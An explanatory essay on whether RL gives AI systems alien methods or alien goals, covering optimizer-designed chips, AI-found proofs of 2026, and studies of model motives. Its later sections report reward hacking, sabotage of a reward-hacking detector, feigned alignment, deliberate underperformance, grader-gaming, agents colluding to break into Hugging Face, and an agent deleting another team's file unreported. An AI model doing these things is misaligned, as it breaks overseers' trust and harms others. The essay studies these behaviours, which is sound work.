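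A newer method produces similarly odd chips without a neural network. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes a program by Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi at the University of Southern California that divides up to seven layers of metal into tiny pixels. Starting from a simple shape such as a spiral, the program adds or removes metal at random, simulates the circuit after each change, and keeps only the changes that improve performance.

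The resulting chip designs look like QR codes. A manufacturer has made some of the chips using standard processes, and the power amplifiers could convert over 30% of their power into signal at the high frequencies used in car radar. Another design, for an amplifier that receives 5G signals, outperformed conventional ones even though each of its stages looked wrong by textbook standards.

Chenna and Hashemi, who has designed such chips for nearly 30 years, say they can't yet explain why the shapes work so well. But nothing in the method resembles thought, human or otherwise. The score depends on performance, not on whether a shape is symmetrical or easy to analyse, so random changes gradually produce a layout that is neither. The program tries only thousands of perhaps 10³²⁴ possible layouts for a single component, so it can't establish that its result is the best possible design, although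 Gruet writes that it continues until it finds one.

### How to judge a strange solution

Four questions help distinguish a new idea from an odd-looking result. The first is whether the scorer is accurate, because a result that depends on a faulty score may not solve the problem.

**Does it exploit a flaw in the scorer?** Testing the solution with a more accurate or independent measure, or building it, can reveal this. Krenn and colleagues calculated each detector's sensitivity at 100 frequencies because using fewer often led to what they call pathological solutions. If a program checks only five frequencies, a detector could score well by being sensitive at exactly those five and almost useless in between. AlphaEvolve's matrix search had a similar risk because a table of weights might multiply matrices almost correctly, so the evaluator rounded the weights to whole or half numbers and required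 an exact result.

**Would an expert have proposed it?** Asking experts works best before they see the answer, because a good idea can seem obvious afterwards. It also helps to ask why they would have rejected it. Adhikari said he would have dismissed the detector design as ridiculous if a student had brought it to him. Yet the theory behind its ring was decades old, so people had the knowledge to try it but apparently not the inclination.

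**Can an expert explain it afterwards?** A useful explanation lets someone predict what will happen when a part changes. Simplifying the design first can help, because an optimizer can leave useless parts in a successful design, much as RL can leave useless words in a chain of thought. Urania, for example, removes parts that don't affect sensitivity. If experts can't explain a solution today, that is weak evidence that nobody ever will, and it is worth recording how long an explanation takes.

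**Does it yield a reusable idea?** One test is whether people can use the idea on a new problem without running the search again. Krenn told Scientific American that once his group understood a solution from an early program called MELVIN, they could immediately generalize it. Mathematicians can reuse AlphaEvolve's table as a component of larger matrix products, but it doesn't give them a method for other sizes.

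The answers differ widely among the cases above.

| Solution | Would an expert have proposed it? | Can experts explain it? | Is there a reusable idea? | Does it exploit the scorer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDev's sorting step | Plausibly, but nobody had | Yes | Yes | No, it sorts correctly |
| AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications | The search method, but not the numbers | They can verify it, but see no clear reason for the numbers | Mainly as a component | No, the check is exact |
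| Detector with the extra ring | Probably not | Yes, after months | Yes | Unlikely, but the evidence is mostly simulation |
| Entanglement-swapping experiment | Krenn first thought it was wrong | Yes | Yes, it connects two areas | No, the experiment worked |
| USC radio chips | No | Not yet | Not yet from the shapes themselves | Unlikely, since manufactured chips work |

The detector and the entanglement experiment resemble AlphaZero's unfamiliar chess concepts, which grandmasters could partly learn. The radio chips are the hardest to understand, although the program that designed them is by far the simplest. We therefore can't reliably judge how sophisticated a designer is by how alien its solution looks.

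### A strange product does not require a changed mind

A system can find an unlikely solution by trying many ordinary ideas and saving those that help. Suppose a program needs 15 improvements in a particular order, and a language model has a 1% chance of writing the next one each time it tries. Its chance of writing all 15 in a single attempt is 0.01¹⁵, or 1 in 10³⁰. If an evaluator recognizes each improvement and a database saves it, the search needs about 100 attempts per step, or 1,500 in total. After the search, the model is still as unlikely to write the whole solution unaided.

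Real searches are harder, because some changes help only in combination. But the example shows how AlphaEvolve can get so far with what Novikov and colleagues describe as thousands of samples, and why its discoveries are poor evidence that RL has changed how language models think. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) uses a similar method to look for grids of zeros and ones that avoid certain patterns, and notes that the whole discovery process takes place without training the model on the problem.

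The quality of the proposals still matters. FunSearch needed millions of samples and gained nothing from larger language models, which suggests that its results depended mostly on the search. AlphaEvolve, by contrast, performs better with stronger models. To find out how much of that benefit comes from RL, researchers could run the same search with a base model and its RL-trained version, giving each the same number of attempts.

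In physics, adding a language model has sometimes made the results easier for people to understand. In *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models* (2024), a model writes a short program that generates designs for a family of experiments, rather than one design at a time. A physicist can read the program and see the rule that connects the designs. The University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* (2026) presents this as a remedy for earlier designs that researchers struggled to interpret. The method found some previously unknown constructions, though Gragera Garcés (2026), in *Meta-design*, notes that it worked within the limits of the model's training.

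Language models have since also helped with practical calculations in physics. Wehlen (2026), in *AI agents act as search tool for more efficient collider physics calculations*, reports that algorithms proposed by AI agents made calculating scattering amplitudes more efficient. Physicists use these amplitudes to predict the results of particle collisions. Like these agents, AlphaEvolve can be described as a search tool.

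AlphaTensor and AlphaDev bear more directly on the question about RL because reward did change their networks, but their discoveries, like AlphaGo's move 37, came from a trained network combined with search. Neither system started from human text, so their results can show that RL finds methods people have missed, but not that it makes a language model lose human habits.

The TTT-Discover system offers a more direct test because it adjusts a language model's weights while working on a particular problem. Researchers could then test the model outside the search on new, related problems. If it used the new idea without being prompted, and its earlier version didn't, the idea would have become part of how the model solves problems. A developer could get the same effect by training a later model to imitate AlphaEvolve's solutions.

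## Examine the mathematical proofs of 2026

Between May and November 2026, language models from OpenAI and Anthropic settled some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. Unlike a radio chip, which has no record of the ideas behind it, a proof consists of steps that have to follow from earlier ones, and specialists can compare those steps with a large human literature. Specialists have mostly recognized the ideas in the proofs they have worked through. The proofs that look least human are also the ones people understand least, and some of their strangeness comes from bad writing.

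### Unit distances

In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made 80 years earlier about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of one unit, each interior point has four partners at that distance, which makes about 2n pairs. A finer grid gives more pairs. With a spacing of a fifth of a unit, a partner can be five steps along a row or column, or three steps in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each interior point then has 12 partners, and with a spacing of 1/65 of a unit it has 36.

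Points in larger and finer grids have more partners, but the number grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. According to OpenAI's announcement, *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, the model's proof constructs arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed positive number. The original proof did not calculate δ.

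Mathematicians soon used the result. In *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes how the model's disproof directly inspired a counterexample on a different question, which Will Sawin and others built almost entirely themselves. People could therefore learn something reusable from the disproof, as they did from the detector with the extra ring, though this doesn't show whether a person would have thought of the disproof first.

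### A weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson explains it by supposing that each whole number x has a 1 in ln x chance of being prime. Adding up these chances gives a very good estimate of the number of primes up to n. For n = 1 trillion, the true count is 37,607,912,018, about 38,000 below the estimate. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than √n, which is 1 million in this example.

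Mathematicians usually state the Riemann hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, whose inputs are complex numbers. Each of the function's nontrivial zeros adds a wave to the count of primes up to n. If the zero's real part is σ, the wave's height grows roughly like n^σ. The hypothesis is that all these zeros lie on the "critical line", where σ = 1/2.

On October 6, OpenAI released hundreds of results at once, including a proof that every such zero lies within 3/8 of that line. Number theorists call a result of this type the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof uses hidden connections between old concepts and no new concepts, although number theorists had long expected that a proof would need new ones. The proof relies partly on techniques that Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn had pioneered.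 Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

Experts had worked through the proof by the time Quanta published its article, 13 days after the release. The proof is the clearest case of a model recombining human ideas, but the combination surprised even a specialist who had developed some of those ideas.

### The Unique Games proof

A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, from the same release, looked much less familiar. A puzzle with many unknown digits illustrates the conjecture. Each clue links two digits so that the value of one determines the other. For example, a clue might require y to be x + 3, with 0 following 9. If some solution satisfies every clue, a computer can easily find it by trying all ten values for one digit and following the clues to the others.

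The conjecture concerns puzzles whose clues conflict. Some have a solution that satisfies 99% of the clues, while in others no solution satisfies even 1%. According to the conjecture, telling the two kinds apart is NP-hard if each unknown can take enough different values. A fast method for doing so would therefore also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) summarizes the conjecture as the claim that such problems can be extremely hard even when a poor approximation is acceptable.

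To prove hardness of this kind, researchers translate a problem they know to be hard into a set of simple clues. They usually write each value in a long, redundant code and check a few positions, allowing for some random errors. The standard "long code" records the answer to every yes-or-no question about a value. If the value has ten possibilities, the code contains 2¹⁰, or 1,024, answers.

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She wrote that the AI proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", which is built recursively and is neither the long code nor the more compact short code. She also found the paper so badly written that she needed AI help to read it. When she asked OpenAI's model Astra what the paper proved about its error test, Astra had to combine statements from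 all over the text.

Her complaint about the writing is weak evidence about the idea, since a clear paper could contain the same code. Her remarks about the code itself are stronger evidence of an unfamiliar method, because she knew the usual constructions well. But they were first impressions, and Aaronson wrote the next day that almost nobody had understood any of the released proofs yet. Moshkovitz still thought a proof using the half-space code, which she considers natural, might exist.

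Another result in the release also departed from the usual approach. Aaronson reports that a new method multiplies n × n matrices in a number of steps that grows like n^2.25, and that it is completely different from the laser method, which was used for the earlier records and which AlphaEvolve had helped to refine.

A proof can reach an unexpected answer without using an unexpected method. In the same release, a model proved that a suitable classical helper makes every quantum operation efficient, the opposite of what most specialists expected. Moshkovitz, by contrast, had never doubted the Unique Games Conjecture, but the construction surprised her. In November, an AI proof settled another conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009 about quantum speedups. Aaronson (2026) notes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he had predicted the answer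 correctly.

### How Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three steps:

1. Number theory supplies an upper limit on a weighted sum over the primes, measured from its expected value. For any small ε, the sum stays below x^(1/2 + 9ε) throughout some stretch from Y to Y^(3/2), and such stretches exist for arbitrarily large Y.
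2. Analysis uses this limit to rule out zeros to the right of the critical line, because their waves would be too high. At x = 10²⁰, a zero with σ = 0.6 would produce a wave of around 10¹², while the limit can be close to 10¹⁰.
3. The zeta function's zeros are symmetric about the line. If there are none to its right, there are none to its left either, so all of them lie on it.

The analysis and the symmetry argument are well understood. The difficulty is in proving the upper limit.

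Alpöge traces that part to Sergei Stepanov's proof of a related hypothesis about equations over finite number systems. Stepanov's method bounds the number of solutions to an equation by building a polynomial that is zero at each solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, with a tenfold zero counted ten times. If the polynomial has a tenfold zero at every solution, there are at most 100 solutions. This repetition, called multiplicity, makes the bound strong. But multiplicity comes from calculus, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

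Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that he had seen work in a simpler setting, and says he guided the work to the right analogous situation. This led him and Claude to theta lifts, an existing technique for turning one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift could imitate some multiplicity, so a chain of lifts could imitate more. For a sum over primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, which is a million lifts when X is 1 trillion. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians, and says Claude made tens of comparable ones.

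According to this account, the strategy came from a person and the main tools came from the literature, but Claude used one of those tools on a scale that amazed an expert. In this respect, the proof resembles AlphaZero's unfamiliar chess plans.

Alpöge, a participant and an Anthropic employee, admits that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics in the proof. Where Claude was the expert, he was paraphrasing a generated summary that he warns might make no sense. He also recognized one of the arguments in OpenAI's published results as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity. If that argument came from a model, some of what looks like the human contribution had already passed through an AI system, much as Go professionals took ideas from programs.

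### Why 17 million lines say little about the method

Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It had about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. The length of a formal proof depends heavily on how someone writes it, so this length is weak evidence of an inhuman way of thinking.

Five days later, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten version that proves the same five theorems. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the compact edition of the rewrite has about 76,000 lines and that the original has over 200 times as many. A second edition, meant to be easier to read, has about 300,000 lines. Claude had already found the proof before the rewrite, so the reduction can't reflect a change in how Claude found it.

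Alpöge first said that a version of the proof in ordinary mathematical language ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this figure a joke, put the true length at 60,000 pages, and said he had made the proof long on purpose because he found big numbers funny. He expects most of it to turn out to be unnecessary.

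Formal proofs also include steps that a person would skip. Alpöge mentions that the first theorem in Claude's long text began by explaining that if σ is not 1/2, it must be greater or smaller. A Lean proof has to include that step too, whoever had the idea for the proof. If a proof relies on an established theorem that is missing from Lean's library, someone has to formalize that theorem as well, whereas an ordinary paper would cite it in one line.

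Readable accounts are still incomplete. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with help from three AI systems, derives the Riemann hypothesis from the upper limit on the prime sum, then reduces that limit to 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but doesn't prove that limit either. Both explain the more familiar parts of the argument but not the part most likely to contain a new idea.

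Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a series of dispatches on mathematics and AI, reported a "human proof" on the day of Alpöge's announcement. The proof is a 940-page manuscript that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI, not a readable version of Claude's proof. Mathematicians are still checking Masullo's manuscript. If it is correct, they can compare a person's proof of the theorem with one that a model helped to find.

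### Recombination or new ideas?

Byrnes sees the mathematical results as further evidence that imitation supplies most of a language model's ability. To understand the most advanced number theory, a teenager has to spend years learning concepts that would have made no sense to them at the start. AlphaZero acquired a comparable body of new knowledge about its games through RL. Byrnes argues that mathematicians need far less study to understand a language model's proof. Those with the right background quickly understand it using concepts they already have, and others can get that background from textbooks that people wrote.

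The quasi-Riemann proof fits this description well. Byrnes wrote the description in July, mainly about unit distances, so it was also a successful prediction. The Unique Games code and the million-lift chain are harder to fit to it. The experts closest to them were astonished or confused in the first days after their release. Aaronson expected mathematicians to need years to distil and reconstruct the ideas in the Riemann proof.

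But a padded archive or a confusing paper can also slow readers down, even if every idea in it is familiar. Radziwiłł, who helped to explain the quasi-Riemann proof, objected that Alpöge's four-page account contained "nonsensical statements" and that the Lean code did not answer the question "why?". A better test than reading time is how much new theory a specialist must learn to follow a clearly written version of the proof. Nobody can run that test yet for the two hardest cases.

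Familiar parts don't show that a proof is unoriginal, either. One reply to Byrnes points out that human discoveries also consist mostly of existing concepts, rearranged by a small new idea. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes a March interview in which the mathematician Terence Tao said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Finding such a connection would count as recombination, but mathematicians prize such connections. Williams thinks the proof is too long and rough to tell yet whether it contains new ideas of wider use.

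Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can tell so far, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. Zador, who is not a mathematician, compares Claude's approach to the brute-force search Deep Blue used to beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests instead that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37 moment". Alpöge's story of a few startling suggestions is closer to move 37, but Alpöge was describing the successes, and a record of all the failed attempts might look much more like search.

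AI and human proofs may differ more reliably in breadth. Alpöge was amazed by how many areas of mathematics the argument used, and Claude supplied technical knowledge that he lacked. Few people master so many fields, though a group of specialists might cover them. Zador tries to measure breadth with an automated map that estimates how evenly a proof's steps are spread across fields. Researchers could use this estimate to compare AI and human proofs, but it partly depends on how someone organized the Lean files.

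AI mathematics doesn't always look strange, either. A model can find something that people missed but that looks natural once they see it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) reacts to an earlier batch of OpenAI results, including one on a problem he had worked on for years as a student. Among the others, he lists a "simple, easy-to-describe" group (a mathematical structure) with a property that researchers had long sought.

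All these cases start from questions that people had already posed. Goedecke (2026), in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise*, distinguishes solving such puzzles from inventing useful concepts, whose value can take decades to judge. Most of the 2026 evidence is about puzzles. The new Unique Games code could become an exception if researchers start using it for other problems.

### What the published proofs leave out

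A finished proof omits the dead ends, so it can't show how a model arrived at the idea. Chains of thought would help, but companies have released few of them. Byrnes gives the example of the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about when a system of polynomials can be reversed. Claude helped Alpöge disprove it in July. Fortune (2026) reports that others had verified the result by the next morning, but without access to the model's reasoning, mathematicians were still puzzled about how it had found the result. Even a published chain of thought would need the tests described earlier, because readable reasoning can misrepresent the computation behind an answer.

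The number of attempts also matters. Kakaes writes in *Transformation* that OpenAI used 10,000 autonomous agents to show that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. If one agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a step, the chance that at least one of 10,000 independent agents finds it is about 63%. The published proof would look the same whether the step was typical of the model or a rare accident that other agents identified as useful.

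Rewriting can also make a proof look more human than it was. Rubinstein deliberately wrote the guide in the style of classical number theory, and Sernau's team rewrote the Lean code. Familiar concepts in a later version may have come from the people and models that rewrote the proof.

Two proofs from November offer an unusual chance to compare systems. The permanent of a matrix is its determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus, so for the rows (a, b) and (c, d) it is ad + bc instead of ad − bc. A conjecture from the 1970s holds that the permanent is far harder to compute. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports that Anthropic released a proof on November 23 and that OpenAI released another later that day. Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an n × n matrix takes at least about n^(c(log n)^(1/3)) operations for some constant c, while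 OpenAI's has 1/4 in place of 1/3. If both proofs use the same central idea, that would suggest the existing literature made it a natural next step, but if the ideas differ, each company's training may have mattered more.

Neither outcome would isolate the effect of RL, because the companies haven't released the base models or the details of their training. Outsiders can't test whether a base model would have proposed the chain of lifts or the new code, given enough attempts. The dispute over selection and discovery therefore remains open for these models, where resolving it would matter most.

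## Separate unfamiliar methods from unfamiliar goals

The strange proofs, chips and chess plans described so far are unfamiliar methods for achieving aims that people chose, such as proving a theorem or winning a game. A more serious worry is that RL could give models aims that no person would have. Methods and aims can change independently, though people sometimes treat strange methods as evidence of strange aims.

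### Four combinations

A system's method is how it reaches a result, and its goal is what it keeps trying to bring about even when that method fails. A goal is familiar if people commonly have it and we understand why.

We can't always tell what a system's goal is from its success at a task. Suppose a coding agent's programs always pass their tests. The agent may be aiming for working programs or only for passed tests, and both aims lead to the same behaviour as long as the tests catch every fault. The two aims can lead to different behaviour when the tests miss a fault or the agent can edit them. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns the score without doing the task the score was meant to measure.

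| | Familiar goal | Unfamiliar goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar method** | A model factors an equation to answer a student's question | An assistant gives sensible editing advice, but only to make the letter "e" more common in print |
| **Unfamiliar method** | AlphaGo plays move 37 to win a game | A system spreads the letter "e" through plans that no expert can follow |

The examples with the letter "e" are invented, but AlphaGo also shows that the same method can serve opposite goals. Its search favours moves that lead to positions with high evaluations. If someone reversed the sign of every evaluation, the same search would favour losing moves. A goal doesn't determine the method either. AlphaGo and Lee Sedol both played to win, but only AlphaGo would have chosen move 37.

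Unfamiliar methods and unfamiliar goals could still have a common cause. If RL rewards only results, it might weaken both a model's human habits and its human motives.

### Byrnes's argument that RL makes systems ruthless

Byrnes expects RL to change motives. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) will by default lie and cheat whenever that serves its aims, and will not care who gets hurt. His main subject there is a future kind of AI built around RL, but he has applied the same reasoning to language models. The combined argument has six premises:

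1. A system that acted at random would almost never found a successful company or invent a new science. If a system does such things, something must explain how it finds the right actions.
2. Only two explanations work in practice. The system may imitate skilled people, or it may want certain outcomes and search for actions that produce them, which Byrnes calls consequentialism.
3. RL produces consequentialism, because it reinforces whatever scores well. Under this pressure, "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". Ability built by RL is therefore ruthless unless designers find a way to prevent it.
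4. Imitation copies people, who mostly aren't ruthless, so it brings human motives along with human skills.
5. Language models still get most of their ability from imitation. They are therefore ruthless only some of the time, but additional RL dilutes the human motives.
6. Imitation can't take a system far beyond what people already know. Developers who want superintelligence will therefore have to rely on consequentialism, whether in language models or in something else.

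Humans look like a counterexample to the third premise, since Byrnes thinks brains also learn by RL. He answers that evolution gave people social instincts, and that nobody yet knows how to build an equivalent into an AI.

The third premise is also too simple for a model that starts from human text, because how strongly RL reinforces cheating depends on what other behaviour earns reward. Suppose a model cheats in 0.1% of its attempts at a task, always successfully, and 30% of its honest attempts succeed. About 0.3% of the rewarded attempts are then cheats. If the model can learn to make its honest attempts reliable, RL with a right-or-wrong reward tends to preserve this proportion, just as it preserved the textbook route in the earlier example. If the task is impossible, every rewarded attempt is a cheat, so RL reinforces only cheating. Cheating can also become the main behaviour if honest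 attempts still fail some of the time however much the model practises.

The fifth premise rests partly on Byrnes's estimate that RL supplies little of a model's information. If a few bits are enough to change a model's goals, this estimate is weak evidence about them. One commenter argued that a model might end up as a ruthless optimizer with some leftover human habits, or as an eager, humanlike assistant with some ruthless instincts, and that we can't tell which from such measurements. Byrnes called this a very reasonable position.

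For the sixth premise, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for thousands of years and asks whether they would develop new sciences, as people did. He thinks they could do so only by keeping the ideas that worked, and that over the centuries this selection would replace what they had learned from people. A reader objected that human inventors also select ideas by results without becoming ruthless, so a system that imitated them well enough might do the same.

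### Anthropic's persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a different account of where an assistant's motives come from. To predict human writing, a model has to predict what all kinds of people and fictional characters would say, so it learns to simulate them. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. On this account, each training example is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is.

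The account explains some puzzling results. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, and the models began to say they wanted to harm people. A programmer who secretly adds security holes is more likely than most to be malicious, even though the code itself has nothing to do with harming people in general. Other researchers found a pattern in GPT-4o's internal activity that increased after such training and strongly controlled the bad behaviour. The same pattern was active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters.

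Even a goal that looks alien can come from human text. Anthropic researchers inserted a statement into Claude Opus 4's reasoning that it must not reveal its secret goal, and let the model fill in the goal. The model wrote "making paperclips", a stock example from stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded such a goal.

Their account allows for goals that no character has. Suppose RL rewards a chatbot for keeping users talking. The model could learn to switch between characters until one holds the user's attention. The switching would prolong the conversation even though none of the characters wanted to. Marks and colleagues also point out that RL can produce goal-directed behaviour without human characters to draw on, as it did in systems such as AlphaGo Zero. They expect language models to reuse existing characters because that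 is easier than building something new, but think models may do this less as post-training grows. They had not noticed such a change during 2025, when post-training expanded substantially.

Byrnes therefore agrees with Marks and colleagues that pretraining supplies humanlike motives, and both would expect today's assistants to behave in mostly human ways. But Byrnes expects further RL to gradually erase these motives, while Marks and colleagues expect it to keep refining a character for as long as some character can earn the reward.

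### Strange reasoning text doesn't settle the dispute

An April 2026 essay argued that models' written reasoning is already evidence against the persona account. It said that if RL only selected among human characters, a model's chain of thought should stay broadly human. Because the chain of thought becomes harder to read under enough RL, the essay concluded that RL must be doing something else and that the persona account "completely breaks" under strong RL.

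The premise that RL makes reasoning unfamiliar is weaker than it looks because, as described earlier, some of the strangest text came from a badly configured server or from later fine-tuning, and some resembles people's private notes. But the Mythos 5 card puzzle shows that long RL can make reasoning almost unreadable, so the argument still needs an answer even if its premise is only partly true.

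The main problem is that the persona account doesn't clearly predict whether reasoning text will stay readable. Marks and colleagues say it should if the model treats the text as the Assistant's thoughts. If the model treats it as scratch work for producing the Assistant's words, the text could become unreadable without any change in the character. Allowing both possibilities protects the account from the objection but makes the account harder to test.

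The essay also infers a change in motives from a change in method. An accountant who invents a private shorthand still has the same reasons for doing the accounts. Mythos 5 was still trying to solve the card puzzle it had been given.

The weaker claim that RL does more than choose among ready-made characters is sound. Marks and colleagues accept that post-trained models contain some internal features that their base models lack, though in one study these were under 1% of the total. Researchers could test whether such changes affect a model's goals by measuring, at several points during its RL, how readable its reasoning is and what it does when the score and the user's wishes conflict. The persona account would be hard to defend if the model began to pursue aims that no plausible character would have, however readable its reasoning was.

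### Cheating can spread to other misconduct

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They gave a pretrained model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by RL on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew allowed cheating. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to do worse things that the training had not rewarded, such as pretending to share its developers' aims and cooperating with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to help write a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. RLHF on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent.

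The researchers then told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated in over 99% of attempts, but the other misconduct fell by 75–90%.

Treating each example as evidence about a character explains why the prompt could matter so much. Suppose the model starts out 99% sure that the Assistant is honest and 1% sure that it is malicious. An honest character would cheat without permission 0.1% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. After one example of cheating, the probability of a malicious character is:

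(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 83%

If the prompt allows cheating and both characters would then cheat 90% of the time, the example isn't evidence for either character, and the probability stays at 1%. These numbers are invented, and Marks and colleagues think that treating all training as this kind of updating is too strong. But the experiment is hard to explain if reward for cheating produces general ruthlessness by itself, because the model earned reward by cheating with or without the prompt.

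Byrnes accepts that inoculation prompting can limit the damage from RL, but still expects more RL to make models more ruthless. The prompt didn't stop the model from learning to cheat, which is consistent with his claim that RL reinforces whatever scores well. But the result is evidence against the inference that a model that learns to cheat on a task will become ruthless in general.

### What o3 learned about graders

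MacDiarmid and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that allowed cheating. OpenAI instead studied o3 during its actual RL for capabilities and found that the model increasingly reasoned about how something outside the scenario might score or monitor it. In one transcript it wrote, "we only care about grade for this conversation". In alignment tests that o3 had not trained on, the share of attempts in which it mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

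The increase also appeared in a test where the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain it. Incentives mattered more. In one test, OpenAI told the model that a score above a threshold would block its release. In this version, o3 reasoned more about being evaluated as RL went on. There was no such increase in a version where a score below the threshold would block release.

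More reasoning about graders didn't always mean worse behaviour. In one test, o3 had to give a safety board a copy of answers it had already submitted in private, which gave it a chance to lie to hide a desire for power. During RL, o3 considered more and more possibilities for what might earn reward, but the share of attempts in which it misbehaved was high from the start and showed no significant net change.

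OpenAI also ran some of the tests from MacDiarmid and colleagues' study on o3 and found no misconduct. It saw no sign of the malicious character that had appeared in the experiments with insecure code. This is consistent with the Anthropic result, because o3 rarely succeeded in reward hacking during the period OpenAI studied and so had little cheating to generalize from. The o3 result shows that RL can make a model think more about its score without making it malicious.

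Training after the RL for capabilities also encouraged this reasoning. In the test with the release threshold, the reasoning appeared in 23.5% of attempts at the end of the capabilities stage and in 54.5% for the released model. Deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. OpenAI suggests that a model could get through alignment training by working out what the graders want instead of adopting the intended motives.

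### Why agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files for METR. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

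Many of the agents had tasks that the test's designers had accidentally made impossible. These agents looked for a general way to pass anyway. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it, and less to steal answers. Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

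The agents knew that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought the information would be useful and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to learn something for the group, which an agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't do. But other agents sometimes recruited them by pointing out that the recruits had already spoiled their own chances of passing, so they may have had less to lose.

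The agents had also misunderstood the test. They already had answers that would have passed, but believed the scorer would check how they got them. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not implemented that check.

These conclusions about motive come mainly from the agents' own reasoning and messages, and AI systems did much of the sorting. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how training produced the behaviour, and most of the activity came from an unreleased model. The incident shows a strong and harmful pursuit of a score, but not how much of it came from RL.

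### Cheating rates vary widely

If RL made models steadily more ruthless, all the leading models should cheat often, since their developers all use RL. The security company Gray Swan measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

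| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Evidently, a model can be trained to be capable without cheating at high rates. The UK government's AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all the institute's capability evaluations, but CyberScoop writes that a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability. The researchers suspected that the tendency came from training and alignment techniques instead.

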